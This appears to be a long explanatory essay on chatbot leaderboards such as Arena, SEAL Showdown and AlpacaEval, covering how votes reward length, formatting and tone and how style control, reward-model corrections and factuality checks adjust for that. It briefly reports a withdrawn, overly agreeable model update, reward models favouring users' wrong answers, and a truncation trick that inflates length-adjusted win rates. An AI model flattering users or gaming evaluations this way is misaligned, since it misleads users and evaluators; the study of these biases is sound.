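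Hind argues that such rankings encourage companies to chase small gains over the leading model instead of solving practical problems. Google's example supports the first part of his argument, that companies advertise their rank, but it doesn't show that Google changed how Gemini writes to obtain that rank.

The top place can change hands quickly. A Gemini model took it on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model took it on 20 November, and Google regained it a day later with another Gemini model. Singh and colleagues think Google must have been testing several versions at once, because building a new model takes much longer than a week. That inference is reasonable, but having a second version ready is also normal in software development.

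Some experienced users noticed that the rankings didn't match their own impressions. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that he became "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model led the board by a wide margin but did worse than he expected in his own use. According to The Decoder, at about the same time he found Claude 3.5 to be among the best models for everyday work, although it ranked much lower. This is one person's experience, and Karpathy may ask different questions from the average voter, so it can't show whether the rankings were wrong.

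### Arena as a business

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. That September it started selling evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks and to businesses that use those models. In a press release, LMArena (2026) said that laboratories including OpenAI, Google and xAI used its evaluations to improve their models for "production use cases and user preferences". This is direct evidence that developers use Arena's results to decide how to change their models, though it comes from a company that benefits from saying so. The press release doesn't specify which changes they made.

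Arena's annualised revenue grew from more than $30 million in December 2025, according to the press release, to $100 million the following June, according to Arena. The company said it raised money at a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026. It raised money again in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to TechCrunch, as relayed in UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

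According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Arena's prices depend on how many battles, votes and prompts a customer uses. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more versions of their models. But it also has a strong reason to keep the public ranking honest, because a rank that companies could buy would soon be worthless as advertising. Singh and colleagues collected their data before Arena started selling evaluations, so their findings about private testing are not evidence that paying customers get better treatment.

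### Predicting the votes

Arena can now estimate a new model's score in under an hour, before people have voted on it. Its AutoEval system uses a reward model trained on millions of visitors' past choices. The system takes a prompt and one of the answers from a battle, has the new model answer the same prompt, and scores both answers. It converts the difference in scores into a probability that the new model would have won, adds these predicted votes to the human votes for other models, and calculates the ranking in the usual way. Arena labels the result as an AutoEval score and updates it once enough people have voted.

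Because AutoEval records a probability instead of a simple win, it is less likely than an ordinary AI judge to exaggerate a mild preference. Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026, then compared its predictions with the scores later models received from people. The two rankings had a correlation above 0.98. AutoEval picked the higher-scoring model over 90% of the time when two models were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap exceeded 15 points.

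These results suggest that AutoEval reproduces voters' overall preferences well, which would include any consistent preference for a style. But a high correlation is easier to reach when the models vary widely in strength, and the leading models are often only a few points apart. Arena says that even human votes can't separate two models that differ by less than 5 points.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to pick the most promising models from a large pool before testing them with people. Meta collected votes on each of its 27 versions, but a developer with a system like this could compare hundreds in a few days. A reward model's errors matter more when it is used to select versions with high predicted scores than when it is used to rank finished products. If the reward model scores some turn of phrase slightly too highly, the versions that use it most will tend to reach the shortlist. Arena's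 published comparison doesn't measure this effect because it covers models as their developers released them. The later human vote would catch a version that only the reward model scored highly, but not one whose style voters also liked.

### How far do the ratings reach?

Meta's entry and OpenAI's update show that two large companies changed a model in response to what people rate highly, and that the changes affected how the model addressed its users. The broader claim that leaderboards have given AI models in general a common style is an inference, though it fits the training experiments, the private testing and the use of rankings in advertisements. Companies also train on labels from their own contractors, AI judges' verdicts and rubrics, all of which can reward length and lists, and customers may want those things too. A model could therefore have learned to use many headings even if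 its developer never looked at Arena.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models were widely used in April 2025 even though Arena's voters ranked them below older rivals, so a company could do well without a high place on the leaderboard. Meta released a more concise version of Maverick to the public than the one it had entered in Arena, so the leaderboard alone probably did not determine the product's style.

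Both companies therefore ended up offering a plainer model than the one people had liked in tests, but this is limited evidence of a move towards plainer answers. Meta didn't say it had made the public version concise because readers preferred it that way, and OpenAI withdrew its update for being too agreeable, not too long or decorated. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the length and layout of each company's successive models on the same prompts, along with any reasons the company gave for the changes.

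OpenAI also responded by relying less on one style for everybody. It wrote that a single default personality can't suit every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. It promised to let users choose from several personalities and correct the model's behaviour during a conversation. Users can then pick a blunt assistant instead of accepting the tone that gets the most thumbs-up from everyone else, but those who pick a flattering one may still get the same bad advice.

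## Can style be separated from substance in a ranking?

Even if users can choose a chatbot's personality, a leaderboard still gives each model one score. Evaluators have therefore tried to estimate how much of a score comes from style and subtract it. Arena introduced an adjustment called style control in August 2024, which later moved Meta's experimental Llama 4 model from second place to fifth. Such adjustments can change a ranking a great deal, but whether the new order is closer to the models' real quality depends on why voters preferred longer or tidier answers.

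### Adding a term for length

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method. LMSYS was the research group that ran Arena at the time. In the basic Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that model A beats model B are the difference between their strengths, a − b. Style control adds another term:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + γ × (difference in style)

The coefficient γ (gamma) measures how much a difference in style affects the votes. A computer estimates γ and the models' strengths together by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The leaderboard uses only the strengths, so its scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

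LMSYS measures a difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

If A writes 500 tokens and B writes 300, the length difference is 200/800, or 0.25. The same gap between answers of 2,200 and 2,000 tokens would count as less than 0.05, because readers would hardly notice it. An illustrative coefficient of 0.8 would add 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to A's log-odds of winning. That is about 35 points on Arena's scale, or 55% of the votes against an equally strong model. If A actually wins 60% of the votes at these lengths, its raw lead is 70 points, and style control attributes about half of it to length.

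Estimating γ requires battles in which the same models differ in style by varying amounts. If A does better against B when its answer is much longer than when the two answers are similar in length, the estimate goes up. The egg example has no such variation, because one model always uses formatting and the other never does. Any division of the 70 points between the model and its formatting would therefore fit those votes equally well.

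The estimate is possible because real models vary their style from prompt to prompt, but they don't vary it at random. A model may write more when a question needs a longer answer or when it has more information about the subject, and then γ includes some of the value of the content.

### Arena's results in 2024

LMSYS adjusted its ranking for length and for the numbers of Markdown headings, lists and bold passages, after putting all four on a common scale. The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on that scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an increase of one standard deviation corresponded to about 43 rating points for length and about 5 for lists.

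Longer answers also tend to contain more formatting, so the effects of length and formatting are hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists in that version was probably a preference for longer answers.

| Model | Place without adjustment | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for Markdown | Adjusted for both |
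|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Under Arena's old rule for ties, three of these models shared sixth place before the adjustment. Afterward, they ranged from 4th to 18th. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tie for first. The leader stayed first in every version, so length and Markdown can't explain its position. LMSYS reported that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank was sixth both before and after the full adjustment.

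LMSYS had set out to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked higher, and Claude lower, than people expected from everyday use. The adjusted ranking fits that experience better. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the adjustment worked, since people who praised Claude may have been using it for different tasks than the typical Arena visitor.

### Emojis and a cheerful tone

Length and Markdown leave out much of what people mean by style. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and the tone of the answers to Arena's regression. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user had written.

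Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of about 98 points, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. These raw figures don't adjust for which models wrote the answers or for their length. Recent models had seemed more expressive than earlier ones, which prompted the study, so cheerful answers may often have come from better models.

The regression allows for both. It gave a coefficient of 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. These coefficients suggest that tone itself was worth much less than 98 points, although they don't convert directly into win rates. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero, at −0.004. If an answer full of emojis wins votes because of its style, its enthusiastic wording is a more likely reason than the emojis.

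With the extra terms, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 model fell in the ranking and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. But tone is hard to classify as mere presentation. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted. A polite reply wouldn't do what the user asked, so the harsh tone is part of the substance.

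### Longer and slower answers on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard whose voters are registered users of Scale AI's chat app. The app occasionally interrupts a conversation to show two anonymous answers, one from the model the person is already using and one from a competitor.

Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Some of the remaining votes were ties. As with tone on Arena, these raw rates also reflect which models tend to write long answers. The report's regression adjusts for length, the number of Markdown elements and the time each answer took to load.

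Users preferred longer answers, richer formatting and, more surprisingly, slower answers. Scale AI suspects that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that factors it didn't measure could explain the pattern. For example, a model may take longer on some questions because it works through them more thoroughly. The regression estimates each model's average strength, so it wouldn't capture the extra quality of those answers.

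| Model | Place without adjustment | Adjusted for loading time | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for Markdown | Adjusted for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth under the combined adjustment, and the adjustment for length alone had the same effect. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost places for the length of its answers but regained some because it was fast.

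OpenAI's o3 rose to fifth when the regression adjusted for Markdown, because it often answered in plain text. People using the app saw less readable answers from o3, so its low unadjusted score was accurate for that app. The adjusted rank is more useful to a developer who plans to ask o3 for formatted answers.

Adjusting a ranking for loading time, which isn't a matter of style, can remove a benefit that takes time to produce. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which works through a problem before it replies, fell from second to seventh under that adjustment. Claude models with extended thinking beat their ordinary versions on harder prompts. But most prompts on Showdown were easier, and even before the adjustment, none of the three thinking versions ranked above its ordinary counterpart.

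### What Arena adjusts for by default

Style control began as an option, but Arena's text leaderboard now applies it by default. Arena's *FAQ* describes it as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model but doesn't list the features it includes. Chen and colleagues said in 2025 that tone and emojis would soon be added to the adjustment in every category, but the FAQ doesn't confirm this change.

Search is an exception. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. Arena publishes both kinds of ranking for text, vision, search and documents.

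Arena's newer corrections, for answers on the left of the screen and for models from the same company as the previous one, work the same way as style control. Each adds a term to the regression and leaves it out of the score. The correction for position is easier to defend than the one for length. An answer is the same on either side of the screen, so any votes it gains from its position are a mistake, but adding 200 words can make an answer more useful.

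### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AI judges need a similar correction. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed one for AlpacaEval, whose judge compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed rival, GPT-4 Turbo. Their length-adjusted win rate is the one that several of the training experiments in earlier sections used. It comes from this formula:

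log-odds that the judge prefers the model = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt term

The function tanh keeps the length difference between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the rival's counts as 0.76 and one two standard deviations longer counts as 0.96, so the effect of extra length soon levels off. The prompt term accounts for the rival being stronger on some prompts than others. Dubois and colleagues estimate the length coefficient φ (phi) separately for each model, whereas Arena uses one coefficient for all models. They then set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rates over all the prompts.

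"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its adjustment for answer length by asking models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After the adjustment, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Some difference should probably remain, because a very concise answer may leave out something useful.

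The adjustment also changed the order of the models. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the rival's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for this increase, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Length could still have affected the ranking despite its closer match with Arena, because Arena's voters also tended to favour longer answers and Arena hadn't yet introduced style control. The closer match suggests that the AI judge favoured length even more strongly than the voters did.

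Adjusting for length also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the rival's and about as long. The short answers then lost and the full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that GPT-4 would do well if its answers were as long as the rival's. Its actual win rate was 3.7%, but its length-adjusted rate was 25.9%.

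The researchers reduced this problem by penalising large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length second. The adjusted rate for the cut-off answers fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the actual rate. A model that answers like this would have little practical use, but the experiment shows that an adjusted win rate is a prediction about answers the judge never saw.

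### Removing length from a reward model

The methods described so far adjust scores after people or AI judges have voted. A developer who trains on a reward model's scores needs to correct the reward model itself. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this with five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 test.

One test used school maths problems, where a solution can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. Each problem had a concise correct solution, a wordy version of it and an incorrect solution. The wordy solutions averaged 477 words, and the other two kinds averaged 171 and 184. If length has no undue influence, a reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or wordy.

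All five models failed this test, but not all in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa did better when the correct solution was wordy. Several newer ones did worse in that case, sometimes scoring a concise wrong solution above a wordy right one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues' correction requires no retraining, whereas using Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterexamples does. Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for the wordy and concise solutions, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that tracks wordiness. They removed each answer's component along that direction before the final scoring step. If the list had only two numbers, such as (3, 4), and the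 first tracked wordiness, the correction would change it to (0, 4).

The correction worked well for the older reward model. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between its scores and the length of the answers fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For one of the newer models, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. Fein and colleagues count this as a success too, because that model had scored long answers too low. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. On a new set of maths problems, with 64 solutions to choose from for each, the corrected models picked a correct one 62.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% before.

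The same technique reduced the reward models' penalty for hedging but was much less successful with sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then scored the user's wrong answer higher between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement either lowered the models' scores for agreeing with users who were right or had other drawbacks. Agreeing with a correct user is part of giving a correct answer, so the researchers couldn't remove the reward for agreement without damaging the reward for correctness.

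A preference for the writing style of particular language models also seems too complicated to remove this way. The correlation between such styles and the reward was weak on average, at about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

Length was easier to handle partly because the researchers could check each maths solution against the right answer. For a travel plan or advice about a rash, someone would first have to decide which extra words were useful.

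### When the extra length is the explanation

LMSYS recognises this problem in its own work. An answer that reasons step by step may be both longer and better, and a regression on votes can't show how much of its success came from length and how much from quality. Suppose longer answers on a site have an average advantage that gives the coefficient of 0.8 used above. Three models each face a rival whose answers are equally accurate and 300 tokens long.

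| What the model writes | Share of votes | Lead before adjustment | Lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, including a useful explanation | 60% | 70 points | 36 points |
| 500 tokens, including 200 of repetition | 45% | −35 points | −70 points |
| 300 tokens, including compliments to the user | 60% | 70 points | 70 points |

The adjustment halves the lead of the model that explains things, although readers had good reason to prefer it. Voters had already marked the repetitive model down, and the formula subtracts another 35 points for an advantage that model never had. The flattering model keeps its whole lead because the regression has no term for compliments. It was level with the model that explains things before the adjustment and is 34 points ahead afterwards.

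Adding a term for compliments to the regression would fix that result but could cause a similar problem elsewhere, because encouragement may be empty in an answer about boiling an egg and useful in one to a nervous student. Whoever chooses the regression's features also decides what counts as quality. LMSYS acknowledges that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

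LMSYS calls length a confounder, an outside factor that distorts a comparison because it affects both of the things a researcher is trying to relate. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, a step through which one thing affects another. Their term fits better, because the model determines the length of its answer, which then affects the vote. Removing the effect of length changes the question to how the models would compare if they all wrote answers of the same length, rather than correcting an error in the ranking.

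How models compare at equal length matters more to a company that will impose a word limit on any model it buys than to someone who will use the model as it comes. Dubois and colleagues list the assumption of equal length as a limitation of their method.

Style control can still improve the incentives for developers. Once Arena subtracts the usual advantage of length, longer answers raise a model's score only if the extra words win more votes than extra words usually do, so routine padding no longer helps. But a developer could switch to a feature that the adjustment doesn't cover, such as the flattery in the example.

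### Is good presentation part of a good answer?

Arena itself now defends some of the preference that style control removes. Arena wrote in 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," because a chatbot has to communicate well with people. For example, a newcomer may find a plain-language research summary more useful than a technical one with the same facts.

The opposing argument is that readers often can't check the facts, so they take a confident tone or a tidy layout as evidence that an answer is right. Hosking and colleagues' results on assertive wording and Steyvers and colleagues' results on longer explanations give this some support. Readers misled this way don't know it, so their votes still count in the answer's favor.

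Both arguments can be true of the same answer. A bold heading can help a patient find the dose of a medicine and also make a wrong dose look official. The two sides disagree mainly about how often style helps and how often it misleads. Style control measures neither, because it subtracts the same number of points for the heading whether the dose under it is correct or dangerous.

Arena instead checks for factual errors directly, using an optional factuality setting that it added to its text and search leaderboards on 14 July 2026 (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). For a sample of battles, the system extracts each claim that can be checked on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison. Arena then fits one score per model to the human votes and factuality results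 combined, giving factuality a weight of 25%.

The first results covered about 130,000 text battles. Answers averaged five checkable claims, 87% of which were true. Models that voters liked were only slightly more factual than others, so human votes are a poor guide to this kind of accuracy. When factuality was given more weight, scores for OpenAI's GPT models generally stayed the same or rose, while scores for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models stayed the same or fell.

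Because the system compares averages, it doesn't account for the number of errors in an answer. An answer with 20 claims, two of them false, gets the same 90% as an answer with ten claims, one of them false. An answer whose only claim is true would beat both. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges that most people would prefer an informative answer that is 90% true to a sparse one that is entirely true, except when the stakes are extremely high. This is one reason human votes keep most of the weight.

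Checking claims handles hidden errors better than subtracting points for headings, because it doesn't penalize clear, accurate answers. But it treats an error the same whether it is presented well or badly, so it can't show whether the presentation kept people from noticing the error.

### What randomised edits could show

In 2024, LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown. In such a trial, researchers would edit one feature of an answer, then randomly show each voter either the original or the edited version beside the same rival answer. Neither the difficulty of the question nor the model's knowledge would affect which version a voter saw, so if the edited version won more often, the cause would be either the edit or chance. In ordinary votes, length isn't randomly assigned, and whatever led a model to write a longer answer may also have made the answer better.

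Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten pairs, as did Soumik, which follows part of this design, but their readers judged answers to questions the researchers supplied. On a live site, people would judge answers to their own questions.

Researchers could separate the effect of explanation from that of padding by testing a short answer against two longer versions of equal length, one that adds a useful explanation and one that adds only repetition. A general deduction for length would be hard to justify if voters preferred only the version with the explanation to the short answer, and easier to justify if they preferred both longer versions equally.

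A second trial could test whether formatting hides mistakes. Each voter would compare a correct answer in plain prose with an answer that gives a wrong dose, randomly assigned to be plain or formatted. If 20% of voters chose the wrong answer when it was plain and 35% chose it when it was formatted, the formatting would have led an extra 15 voters in 100 to choose it. No regression on Arena's past votes can produce that figure, because the votes don't record which answers were correct.

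Researchers would need a different measure to find out whether formatting also helps. They could give people a correct answer in one of the two formats and ask them to find the dose. If those with the formatted version found it faster and made fewer mistakes, at least some of the preference for formatting would reflect a real benefit.

Such trials have practical difficulties. An edit can change the substance by accident, as some of GPT-4o's rewrites did, so someone has to check each pair. Arena would also have to keep the votes on edited answers out of the ranking, because the model wouldn't have written what the voter saw. An edit that improves a recipe may spoil a poem, so researchers would have to repeat the trial for different kinds of prompt before using the results to adjust a leaderboard.
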